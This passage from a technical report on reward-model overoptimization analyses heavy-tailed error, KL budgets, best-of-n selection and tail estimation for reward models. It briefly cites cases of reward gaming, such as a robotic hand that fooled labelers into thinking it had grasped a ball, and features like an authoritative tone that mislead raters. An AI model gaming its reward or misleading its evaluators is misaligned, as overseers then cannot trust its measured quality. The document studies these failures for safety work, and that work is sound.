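A claim in a safety case has to be one that evidence could support or refute. The conditions in the theorems don't meet this requirement, because they describe what happens as scores go to infinity, and a real reward model's scores never do.

### Why real rewards are never literally heavy-tailed

A reward model has a finite vocabulary and reads a limited number of tokens, so it can score only finitely many sequences, and its scores have a maximum. If each sequence also has a finite true utility, the error has a maximum too. Kwa and colleagues point out in a footnote that a distribution over a finite set cannot be heavy-tailed in the technical sense. Their Theorems 1, 3 and 5 therefore never apply to a real reward model. The success results, Theorems 4 and 6, don't apply either, because they require a true utility with no upper limit.

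*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* calls reward models "unbounded by construction" because their last layer is linear and can output any number. This and the previous claim are both right, because the design sets no limit in advance, but once training has fixed the weights, some sequence gets the highest score. Nobody can find that sequence by searching, because there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences by Kwa and colleagues' estimate.

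A limit that is far away makes little difference. Take the power-law error from the earlier example, which exceeds 10,000 in one output in a trillion, and cap it at a million. The policy that raised this chance to 1 in 1,000 still costs 0.02 nats, and it still raises the mean error by 15, to within a thousandth. Other policies do more damage for the same 0.02 nats:

| Cap on the power-law error | Largest rise in mean error for 0.02 nats |
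|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 610 |
| None | No limit |

All four capped errors are bounded and therefore light-tailed by definition, but only the last two are harmful at this budget. To account for this, Kwa and colleagues call an error "effectively heavy-tailed" if it takes on sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. This definition is sensible, but it doesn't specify how large the values must be. The right-hand column of the table shows how large.

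### The largest rise in error within a KL budget

Let Q be the reference distribution and d the KL budget, in nats. The finite version of the tail condition concerns the largest rise in mean error that any policy P within the budget can produce:

$$r(d) = \max_{P:\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)\,\le\, d} \; \mathbb{E}_P[X] - \mathbb{E}_Q[X].$$

To calculate it, pick any λ > 0 for which the average of $e^{\lambda X}$ is finite, and let $Q_\lambda$ be the distribution that multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{\lambda X}$ and rescales. Writing out the logarithms gives

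$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q_\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[X] - \log \mathbb{E}_Q[e^{\lambda X}].$$

The first term on the right is never negative, so dropping it leaves the upper limit on the mean already used to illustrate Theorem 2. Subtracting the original mean and choosing the best λ gives

$$r(d) = \min_{\lambda>0} \frac{\log \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[e^{\lambda (X-\mathbb{E}_Q[X])}\right] + d}{\lambda}.$$

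The two sides are equal because the dropped term is zero when P is $Q_\lambda$ itself, so the policy $Q_\lambda$ whose KL divergence is exactly d reaches the limit. (If the budget is large enough to put all the probability on the outputs with the largest error, r(d) is simply the largest error minus the mean.)

For a normal error with standard deviation σ, the logarithm is $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$. The best λ is $\sqrt{2d}/\sigma$, which gives $r(d) = \sigma\sqrt{2d}$. If the error always lies between −B and B, the logarithm is at most $\lambda^2B^2/2$ by Hoeffding's lemma, so r(d) is at most $B\sqrt{2d}$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees* derives the same two limits for the reward itself, and adds that no better training algorithm can exceed them. For tails closer to exponential, its limit includes an additional term proportional to d.

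| KL budget d (nats) | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Exponential error, mean 1 | Power-law error capped at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 430 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 12.6 | 3,900 |

Knowing only the range of the error is rarely enough for a useful bound. With B = 1,000,000 and d = 0.02, the formula $B\sqrt{2d}$ allows the mean error to rise by 200,000, but the true maximum for the capped power law is 610. When d is 2 nats or more, the formula gives at least 2B, and no change of policy could raise the mean error by more than 2B.

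### From the error to true utility

Because V = U − X, the rise in true utility is the rise in the proxy minus the rise in the error. So for every policy within the budget,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[V]-\mathbb{E}_Q[V] \;\ge\; \big(\mathbb{E}_P[U]-\mathbb{E}_Q[U]\big) - r(d).$$

A developer can measure how much the proxy rose. If it rose by more than r(d), true utility must also have risen, whether or not error is independent of utility.

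Because the inequality does not assume independence, its guarantee can be conservative. Suppose V and X are independent standard normals and d = 2. The KL-optimal policy raises the proxy by 2.83, and r(2) is 2, so the inequality guarantees that V rises by at least 0.83, while the actual rise is 1.41. In the backward proxy, where X = −2V, the proxy rises by 2 and r(2) is 4. The inequality then guarantees only that V falls by no more than 2, and V falls by exactly 2.

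The check is inconclusive in the three-response example. Choosing the best of four raises the proxy by 0.06 and uses 0.47 nats of KL divergence. Some policy within that KL budget could raise the mean error by 0.12, so the inequality cannot rule out a 0.06 loss in true quality, though true quality actually rises by 0.10.

For best-of-n, a tighter limit is available. The error of the chosen output cannot exceed the largest error among the n outputs drawn, so the mean error can rise by at most the expected maximum of n errors minus the ordinary mean. Under the power-law error, best-of-100 can raise the mean by at most 4.8. A policy free to spend the same 3.62 nats in any way it could would raise it by about 1,500 even with the cap at 10,000. A KL budget thus says little about heavy-tailed error unless one also knows how the policy will use it. (In the three-response example, the tighter limit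 is 0.09, which still exceeds the proxy's gain.)

### What a developer has to supply

For best-of-n, the upper bound log(n) − (n−1)/n can serve as the KL budget. For a trained policy, the KL divergence must be estimated. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) warns that this is a very high-dimensional estimate from a finite sample, and that training can exploit errors in it. The policy that exploits the power-law error uses its extreme outputs once in 1,000 responses, so a sample of 500 would miss them about 61% of the time, and the estimated divergence would then be close to zero. The paper also warns that policies with equal KL divergence can behave very differently, and reports large differences in response length that the estimates did not reflect. This matters less here because r(d) already covers the worst policy within the budget.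 Underestimating d is a serious problem, because the guarantee then covers the wrong set of policies.

The errors must be sampled from the reference distribution, which is the policy that the KL divergence is measured from, with the same prompts and sampling settings. An error that occurs once in a trillion responses under one policy may occur once in a thousand under another. Preference data determine only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so the developer should center the errors within each prompt and average the logarithm in the formula over prompts.

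The **tolerable error** has to be in units of true utility, and it follows from the gain the developer needs. If training raises the proxy by 3 points and the developer wants a true gain of at least 1, the error can rise by at most 2.

Checking the condition still requires knowing about rare outputs. For the power law capped at 10,000, r(0.02) depends mainly on outputs that occur about once in a trillion samples.

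### The scale of the reward

Another problem with the tail condition is that the error depends on the scale of the proxy, while best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If h is any increasing function, replacing U with h(U) leaves every choice unchanged, but the error becomes h(U) − V, which can have a different tail.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such a function, which raises the size of each score to a power κ and keeps its sign. With κ = 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 4 becomes 65,536. If the original scores are normal, the transformed scores are heavy-tailed for any κ above 2.

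Suppose V and X are independent and normal. Best-of-n on the original proxy raises V without limit as n grows, and so does best-of-n on the stretched proxy, because it picks the same outputs. Yet the stretched proxy's error has a far heavier tail than V. This doesn't contradict Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues, because the new error is no longer independent of V and tends to be largest where V is high. Transforming the scores can also remove a heavy tail without preventing failure. Replacing each score with its percentile puts every score between 0 and 1, but if best-of-n failed on the original scores, it fails in the same way on the percentiles.

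For best-of-n, then, the tail of the error depends partly on the scale chosen for the scores. The same is true of some training methods. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to imitate best-of-n. Its objective depends on a response's score only through the probability that a random reference response scores lower, so applying an increasing function to all the scores leaves the objective unchanged.

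*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) concludes that a reward model only has to be right up to an increasing function, since changing that function "won't affect optimization results". This is correct for ranking outputs at inference, the paper's intended use, but wrong for training with a KL penalty, because the factor $e^{U/\beta}$ in the optimal policy depends on the size of the scores. With β = 1, this factor is 2.7 times larger for a response that scores 2 than for one that scores 1. Raising the scores to the eighth power makes them 256 and 1, and the ratio becomes about 10¹¹⁰. Multiplying all scores by a constant is equivalent to dividing β by it, but no change in β can undo a nonlinear transformation.

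Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, against a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy reward model for up to 1,500 steps. A stronger reward model provided the gold reward, which stood in for true utility. They set the scale κ to 1, 6, 8 and 10. With a KL penalty and κ above 1, the gold reward first rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. The ranking of responses was the same at every κ, so the scale alone changed the outcome. This shows that scale can matter this much, but the experiment used only one small policy and one penalty weight, so the effect may not be typical.

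Compressing the scores has the opposite effect. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) replaces the reward U with its log-sigmoid, log σ(U), which flattens out at high values. Raising U from −2 to 0 then adds 1.43 to the transformed reward, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 0.11. Training on the transformed reward needed a weaker KL penalty to reach the same KL divergence, because improving responses that already scored well added little reward.

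A developer who trains with a KL penalty therefore has to check the reward as training uses it, after any normalization or transformation. The inequality for true utility also holds if the developer rescales the proxy after training and measures the rescaled proxy on the trained policy, but this rescaling doesn't change the policy itself.

### What selection by rank needs

Best-of-n ignores the units of the score, so a developer can choose them freely. The best choice is to replace each score u with g(u), the average true utility of outputs with that score. The error then averages zero at every score, so selecting by score cannot raise the mean error, and any gain in the rescaled proxy is a gain in true utility. This works only if g never falls as u rises, because otherwise the replacement would change the ranking. Best-of-n therefore needs the condition on g from the discussion of independence.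 Stated without units, it requires that mean true utility never fall as outputs rank higher.

When answers are simply right or wrong, this condition concerns the shape of the scorer's ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers above each threshold against the share of wrong ones. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that this shape determines the accuracy of best-of-n and of rejection sampling, which draws answers until one scores above a threshold. Applying an increasing function to the scores leaves the curve unchanged. Suppose half of all answers are right. If a threshold passes 1% of the right answers and 0.1% of the wrong ones, 91% of the answers that pass are right. If a stricter threshold passes 0.01% of each, accuracy falls back to 50%.

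Good results at a small n do not establish the condition for a larger one, because expected true reward can change direction more than once as n grows. Suppose an answer is right only if the reward model ranks it between the 80th and 98th percentiles or in the top 0.01%. Best-of-n is then right 18% of the time at n = 1, 71% at n = 10, 3% at n = 250 and 63% at n = 10,000. This contradicts a theorem stated by Khalaf and colleagues that would make the condition easier to check. The theorem says that expected true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, for any bounded true reward. It needs the further assumption that average true reward changes direction at most once as rank increases. The example agrees with a result of Dorner and colleagues, that performance with little computation generally cannot predict performance with a lot.

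So a check has to include outputs ranked as high as the ones selection will choose. With best-of-100, about 5% of the chosen outputs come from the top 0.05% of reference outputs.

### A specification for the checks

| What to fix or show | Training within a KL budget | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The prompts, reference policy and sampling settings | The same |
| Amount of optimization | The largest KL divergence d, with a margin for estimation error | The largest n |
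| Proxy | The reward exactly as training uses it | Only the ranking |
| True utility | A named stand-in, in units in which one can state the gain required | The same |
| Requirement | The proxy's measured rise minus r(d) is at least the gain required | Mean true utility does not fall with rank, as far up as best-of-n will select |

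## Measuring the tail of a trained reward model

How much a KL budget lets the mean error rise depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Measuring errors directly requires true utility, so researchers usually measure the tail of the reward itself. Kwa and colleagues treat a light-tailed reward as a strong indication of light-tailed error, although heavy tails in utility and error can cancel out in the sum. A measurement has five steps:

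1. Choose the source of the outputs, normally the reference policy under the conditions of training.
2. Draw many outputs, score them, and subtract each prompt's average score.
3. Plot the scores against the quantiles of a normal and an exponential distribution.
4. Estimate a tail index from the largest scores, using several cutoffs.
5. Search for high-scoring outputs that random sampling would miss.

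### Quantile plots and the Hill estimator

A quantile plot shows the sorted scores against the values a reference distribution would have at the same ranks. The points form a straight line if the scores follow that distribution. With the scores on the vertical axis, an upward bend at the right end indicates a heavier upper tail than the reference distribution's, and a downward bend indicates a lighter one. The plot against an exponential distribution matters most here because heavy tails are defined by comparison with exponentials. Scores can have a heavier tail than a normal distribution and still be light-tailed.

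The mean excess is the average amount by which scores above a threshold exceed it. As the threshold rises, the mean excess stays constant for an exponential distribution, falls for a normal one and rises for the common heavy-tailed ones.

The Hill estimator is the standard estimator for power-law tails. Sort the n scores so that $U_{(1)}$ is the largest, choose a cutoff K, and average the logarithms of the top K scores relative to the next one down:

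$$\hat\xi_K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\frac{U_{(i)}}{U_{(K+1)}}.$$

If the tail is a power law, $\bar F(x) = x^{-a}$, the result estimates ξ = 1/a, so a larger ξ means a heavier tail. Its standard error is about $\xi/\sqrt{K}$. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) describes the trade-off in choosing K. A small K makes the estimate noisy because it uses only the most extreme scores, while a large K biases it by including ordinary scores, which do not follow a power law even when the tail does.

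The table shows what 30,000 scores from five known distributions would give at three cutoffs without sampling noise. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, and the other three are heavy-tailed.

| Distribution | Hill, K = 3,000 | K = 300 | K = 30 | Mean excess, top 3,000 | Top 300 | Top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Exponential | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
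| Log-normal | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 8.2 |
| Stretched exponential, $\bar F(x) = e^{-\sqrt{x}}$ | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 15.8 |
| Power law, $\bar F(x) = x^{-3}$ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 5.0 |

At K = 3,000, the Hill estimates for the normal, exponential and power-law distributions are all close to 0.3. At K = 300, the estimates distinguish the light tails from the heavy ones, but those for the log-normal and the power law differ by only 0.01, less than the standard error of 0.02. At K = 30, the standard error for the power law is 0.06, so a real sample could easily give 0.28 or 0.39. An estimate at a single cutoff is therefore weak evidence about the tail. Researchers usually plot the estimate against K and look for a flat stretch, which would indicate a power law.

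The Hill estimate also depends on where zero falls on the score scale, which preference data do not determine. For the power law at K = 300, adding 10 to every score lowers the estimate from 0.33 to 0.13, the value for a normal distribution. Subtracting 3 instead raises it to 0.68. Shifting the scores does not change the mean excess, so it is a safer choice for reward models.

### Heavy tails with an index of zero

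The largest of many draws, once shifted and rescaled, can approach only three types of distribution, by a well-known theorem in statistics. The sign of the extreme-value index ξ distinguishes the three types. The index is positive for power laws, whose maxima approach a Fréchet distribution, and zero for normal and exponential distributions, whose maxima approach a Gumbel distribution. It is negative for some distributions with a highest possible value, such as the uniform, whose maxima approach a Weibull distribution.

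Log-normal and stretched-exponential distributions have an index of zero, as the normal distribution does, but they are heavy-tailed by the theorems' definition. Kwa and colleagues list both as subexponential, so either kind of error can meet the conditions of their Theorem 5. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) matches heavy-tailed distributions with the Fréchet type and light-tailed ones with the Gumbel type, which has an index of zero. This fits the paper's examples, a power law and a normal distribution, but not log-normal or stretched-exponential distributions.

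In principle, the mean of a log-normal error can rise far more than that of a normal error for the same KL divergence. The log-normal error in the table exceeds 1.2 million with a probability of about 8 in 10⁴⁵. A policy that raised this probability to 1 in 10,000 would increase the mean error by about 130, with a KL divergence of 0.009 nats. At that divergence, the mean of a normal error with the same standard deviation could rise by only 0.3.

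An index near zero, or a Hill plot that never flattens, is evidence against a power law but not against a heavy tail. Zhang and colleagues classify tails by a parameter θ, where the tail probability falls at least as fast as $e^{-(t/b)^\theta}$ and b sets the units. A normal distribution has θ = 2 and an exponential one θ = 1, while values of θ below 1 allow heavy tails. Every tail that follows this formula exactly has an extreme-value index of zero, whatever its θ. The mean excess does separate these tails, because it rises with the threshold when θ is below 1 and falls when θ is above 1.

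### The experiments of Kwa and colleagues

Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models that had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. One was an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B, and the other was Starling 7B-alpha. They used two sources of outputs. The first was 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with every token drawn uniformly at random. The second was 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, which the chat model Llama 7B-chat generated at temperature 1 from a start of five random tokens. (Their text names Llama 7B-chat as the second model that scored the random sequences, but the plots carry Starling's name, and Llama 7B-chat is not a reward model.)

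| Reward model | Outputs | What the plots show | Reading by Kwa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 random sequences | Close to normal | Light-tailed |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 30,000 random sequences | Heavier than normal; one outlier on the exponential plot; Hill estimate near 0.20 over part of its range and unstable elsewhere | Ambiguous |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 16,000 sequences from Llama | Close to normal, with a longer lower tail; exponential plot bends downward; Hill estimate never settles | Light-tailed |

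It is unclear from the Hill estimate whether the tail is heavy. A stable value of 0.20 would suggest a power law with an exponent of 5, which is heavy-tailed, but exponential scores, which are not, also give about 0.2 when K is 1% of the sample. Adding a constant to every score would also change the estimate. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama outputs because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

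For the Llama outputs, their strongest evidence is the downward bend in the exponential plot, which a log-normal tail would not produce if the sample reached far enough into it. The unstable Hill estimate is weaker evidence, because it should stabilize only for power laws, not for all heavy-tailed distributions as they write. The outputs also differ from those in real training because they began with five random tokens instead of a user's request. The plots pool all the scores, so they don't show whether a few kinds of prompt have much heavier tails than the rest.

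Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary outputs. Its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.7.

To see whether a policy could exploit this sequence, suppose it produces the sequence a fraction α of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. If q is the sequence's original probability, the KL divergence is approximately α log(α/q). For α = 1%, that is

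$$0.01 \times (\log 0.01 + 1339.7) = 13.35 \text{ nats}.$$

The average reward rises by 0.01 × (2.24 − 0.33), or about 0.02. (Kwa and colleagues report 0.02571, which does not match their inputs.) With the same 13.35 nats, selection could raise the average far more by keeping only the best 1 in 630,000 outputs. If scores are normal, those outputs average 4.9 standard deviations above the mean.

Favoring this sequence takes so many nats because it is almost as improbable as random text. Its log-probability averages about −10.1 per token, and choosing uniformly from Llama's 32,000 tokens would give −10.4. A sequence that improbable would have to score more than 1,300 points above average to add one point of mean reward per nat. A sequence with a log-probability of −50 would need to score only about 50 points above average, but neither 16,000 samples nor a search for reward alone would be likely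 to find one. A better search would look for a high ratio of excess reward to negative log-probability.

### Later measurements

Yano and colleagues scored a much larger set of outputs with six newer reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench 2, including four from the Skywork series. The outputs came from an existing dataset with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems are in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. With so many responses to each problem, they could study each problem's scores separately instead of pooling them.

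For the part of the data in which Pythia-12B answered MATH competition problems, they fitted nine standard distributions to the scores and tested each fit. The results for wrong answers under Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model are typical of that series. A normal distribution passed the test on 9% of problems. Student's t-distribution, which adds heavy tails, also passed on 9%. A skew-normal distribution, which adds asymmetry but keeps the tails light, passed on 41%. These scores therefore differ from a normal distribution mainly because they are asymmetric, not because they have heavy tails. The fits are weaker evidence about extreme scores, because ordinary scores largely determine how well a whole distribution fits.

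The source of the outputs also affects the shape of the tail. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's wrong answers had a shorter upper tail than lower tail under all six reward models. On MATH problems answered by Pythia-12B, wrong answers had a longer upper tail under four of the same six reward models. A developer who measures the tail on one policy and one kind of problem therefore cannot assume it has the same shape for other policies or problems.

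Hsu and colleagues also found large differences between prompts, but they use "heavy-tailed" in a different sense. They rescale scores to run from 0 to 1 and study the gap between each score r and the maximum. Their model is

$$\Pr(1 - r \le u) \approx u^{1/\kappa}.$$

A large κ means that many responses score close to the maximum, which they call a heavy tail. By the theorems' definition, however, every distribution of this kind is light-tailed, because its scores have a fixed maximum. Its extreme-value index is −κ, so a larger κ makes the index more negative.

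Hsu and colleagues estimate κ by applying the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − r). They scored 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, and found values of κ ranging from light to heavy by their definition. They use these estimates to decide how cautiously to select responses to each prompt. They set K to √n, so 1,024 responses give K = 32 and a standard error of about 18% of κ. With 50 responses, K is 7 and the standard error is about 38%, and they warn that estimates from fewer than 50 responses can vary widely.

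The estimate of κ also depends on the assumed maximum score. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, κ is 1. If the developer wrongly assumes that scores can reach 2 and divides them by 2, the estimate from 1,024 responses falls to about 0.015, because no response scores near the assumed maximum. For a reward model with no known maximum, the estimate may therefore depend more on the rescaling than on the scores.

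In most published measurements, ordinary outputs have light-tailed scores, and Zhang and colleagues report the same impression of common open reward models. But 2026 work on adversarial weaknesses, including an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, found that deliberately exploiting a reward model can produce a much heavier upper tail than ordinary outputs do.

### How far a sample reaches

The highest-scoring of 30,000 outputs is a single example of best-of-30,000, which corresponds to 9.3 nats of selection by the formula log(n) − (n−1)/n. One example is not enough to estimate an average. Dividing the sample into 100 batches of 300 gives 100 examples of best-of-300, but that corresponds to only 4.7 nats.

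A sample may miss rare outputs entirely. Suppose one output in a million comes from a separate, heavy-tailed component, such as an unusual format to which the reward model gives erratic scores. A sample of 30,000 outputs misses this component with probability $(1 - 10^{-6})^{30{,}000}$, or about 97%. The quantile plots, the Hill estimate and the mean excess would then describe only the other outputs.

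Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved a general version of this problem in 1956. If we assume only that a distribution has a finite mean, no sample of any fixed size can give a useful upper confidence limit on that mean. To show this, they mixed a very rare component with very large values into the distribution. For example, adding an error of 10 million to one output in a million raises the mean error by 10, but 97% of samples of 30,000 outputs would include none of the changed outputs. The same argument applies to r(d), the largest rise in mean error within a KL budget of d nats, because the rare component also raises r(d). An upper limit on r(d) therefore requires an assumption about the unsampled outputs.

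An estimate of r(d) from the sample alone can be far too low. The power-law error capped at 10,000 has a true r(0.02) of 10. The largest of 30,000 draws from it is typically about 35, so the sample resembles one from a power law capped at about 35. The estimate would usually lie between 0.18 and 0.34, the values of r(0.02) for caps of 10 and 100.

Increasing the sample size helps much more with best-of-n than with a KL budget. If a sample of outputs contains no huge error, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate of such errors is below 3 divided by the sample size. The table shows what could still happen if the rate were exactly that high.

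| Outputs sampled without a huge error | Highest rate still possible (95% confidence) | Chance that best-of-100 draws one | Largest share of a policy's responses that could contain one, for 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 16% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 5.9% |

From the first row to the last, the risk for best-of-100 falls by a factor of 100,000. The share that a policy could reach with 1 nat of KL divergence falls by less than a factor of three, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of an output's rarity. Training would still have to find these outputs, which may be difficult. But more sampling alone cannot guarantee safety for every policy within the KL budget. A developer who wants that guarantee also needs a limit on how large the errors can be.

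Compute is a further obstacle. Kwa and colleagues used about 5 GPU-hours for their plots, which cover 76,000 scores. At a similar rate, 3 million scores would take about 200 GPU-hours, which is feasible, but 3 billion would take about 200,000. Ruling out errors that occur once in a trillion outputs would take about 200 million GPU-hours.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, made a similar argument in 1993 about software that lives depend on. Showing with 95% confidence that such software fails at most once in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years on 1,000 machines. Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to avoid so much testing. They found that extrapolating from the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults still required too much testing. The other way was to run several separately written programs and assume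 that they fail independently, but they concluded that experiments cannot justify that assumption at such low failure rates.

### Extrapolating to unsampled outputs

Extrapolation replaces some of the missing samples with an assumption about the tail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to predict failures that appear only when a model handles many more requests than developers tested. For each test request, they measure the probability p that the model responds with a given harmful behavior, such as explaining how to make a dangerous chemical. They convert p into a score,

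$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises as the behavior becomes more likely. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score higher. Extending the line gives a forecast for the highest score among many more requests.

They tested this by using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, this rose to 86%. The average error across all settings was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

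The method's two main assumptions are that the test requests come from the same distribution as the later ones and that the tail of ψ has the Gumbel form, which makes the line straight. Jones and colleagues add that forecasts from only ten scores depend heavily on which requests are in the test set, and that the set may be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves.

The table predicts the 1-in-a-million score by extending a straight line through the 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 scores. A straight line on this plot represents an exponential tail, so applying this method directly to reward scores would assume they are light-tailed, whatever their true distribution, when that is the question to be tested.

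| Distribution | Forecast for the 1-in-a-million score | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Exponential | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Log-normal | 57 | 116 |
| Power law, $\bar F(x) = x^{-3}$ | 26 | 100 |

The forecast is slightly too high for the normal distribution and far too low for both heavy-tailed ones. Taking the logarithm of each score first would make the forecast exact for the power law, but only because doing so assumes a power law. No transformation would help with a separate component that occurs once in a million outputs and does not appear among the ten highest scores.

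Other methods use the model itself instead of a curve fitted to its scores. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two ways to estimate how often a random input leads a small language model to produce a particular rare output. The first, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the output and corrects for how much the search favored them. The second fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates from it. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

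For a reward model, the rare event would be a score above some threshold t. If a modified policy P produces high scores more often than the reference policy Q, one can sample from P and weight each output y by Q(y)/P(y):

$$\Pr_Q(U > t) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\mathbf{1}\{U > t\}\,\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}\right].$$

The indicator **1**{U > t} is 1 if the score exceeds t and 0 otherwise. The formula is exact if P can produce every high-scoring output that Q can. But if P almost never produces some kinds of high-scoring output, a finite sample will usually give too low an estimate. So although importance sampling can reveal a heavy tail that ordinary sampling misses, a low estimate does not prove that the tail is light.

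*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. One method it covers splits the model's final internal state into two parts, one pointing toward the rare output and one containing everything else. It then combines the first part from each sample with the second part from every other sample, so 30,000 samples give 900 million combinations.

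The method requires the two parts to be independent, but its preparation step guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, which can bias the estimate. Suppose each part is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, except that in one output in 1,000 both are drawn from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation. The parts are uncorrelated, but not independent. Their sum exceeds 12 in about 2.3 outputs per million, but recombining them gives an estimate of only 0.15 per million, because it rarely pairs two parts from the wider distribution.

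## Checking how error depends on true quality

A reward model with light-tailed scores can still fail if its errors favor poor outputs. Testing for this requires the outputs' true utility, which nobody can observe directly, so every test uses a stand-in: human labels, a stronger reward model, or a program that checks answers.

### What each stand-in can show

Human labels come closest to what a developer usually wants, but they are expensive, and people can be fooled. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it. A reward model trained on such labels learns the labelers' mistakes, so collecting more labels from the same people will not reveal them. Wang and colleagues give an authoritative tone and neat formatting as examples of features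 that win approval by misleading labelers.

A stronger reward model can serve as the gold reward and score millions of outputs, including the rare ones with the highest proxy scores. But it reveals only the proxy's errors that it doesn't share, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models are substantially correlated with one another.

Programs that check answers give the most reliable verdicts, but only on tasks such as mathematics and programming. They usually check only the final answer. Wang and colleagues point out that a correct guess with fabricated reasoning then counts the same as a valid solution.

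The stand-in's own errors also affect which test to run. Let the stand-in be S = V + e, where e is its error. The proxy's measured error is then U − S = X − e, where X is its true error. Suppose V, X and e are independent and all have variance 1. The measured error then has a correlation of −0.5 with the measured quality S, because e is subtracted in the first and added in the second. A plot of measured error against measured quality would therefore show a dependence even though X is independent of V.

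Averaging the stand-in at each proxy score avoids this problem, since

$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid U=u] = g(u) + \mathbb{E}[e \mid U=u],$$

where g(u) is average true utility at score u. If the stand-in's error is unrelated to the proxy score, the last term is constant, and the measured curve rises and falls exactly where g does. Noisy labels are then good enough, provided there are many of them. Shared errors are a different matter. If the proxy and the stand-in both equal V + B, where B is the same liking for long answers, they agree on every output and the test finds no error at all.

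### Whether a light-tailed reward can hide a heavy-tailed error

Kwa and colleagues infer the error's tail from the reward's tail. This fails if heavy tails in utility and error cancel out, which they call unusual and don't expect in practice. It could happen in a case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe, where the proxy gives ordinary scores to a few disastrous outputs. An output with a true utility of −1,000 and a score of 0 has an error of +1,000. The error's upper tail then mirrors the lower tail of true utility, and neither tail appears in the scores.

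The disagreement comes down to independence. If error and utility are independent, then for any constant c,

$$\Pr(U > t) \;\ge\; \Pr(V \ge -c)\,\Pr(X > t + c).$$

If the error is independent of V, and c is chosen so that V is at least −c half the time, then scores above t are at least half as common as errors above t + c. A heavy upper tail in the error would therefore also appear in the scores, so Kwa and colleagues are right to infer light-tailed error from light-tailed scores in this case. But they doubt that the error and V are independent, and without independence, light-tailed scores are little evidence about the error.

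El-Mhamdi and Hoang call their argument "somewhat speculative", but they illustrate it with a simulation. They drew 100,000 settings for a simple recommendation algorithm and simulated 100 rounds with a user whose tastes drift toward whatever the algorithm recommends. The measure, which underestimated this drift, had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The setting with the highest measure scored 61,099 but had a true value of only 986, while the best setting had a true value of 56,539. The error of about 60,000 came almost entirely from the low true value, since the score was only 8% above the best setting's true value.

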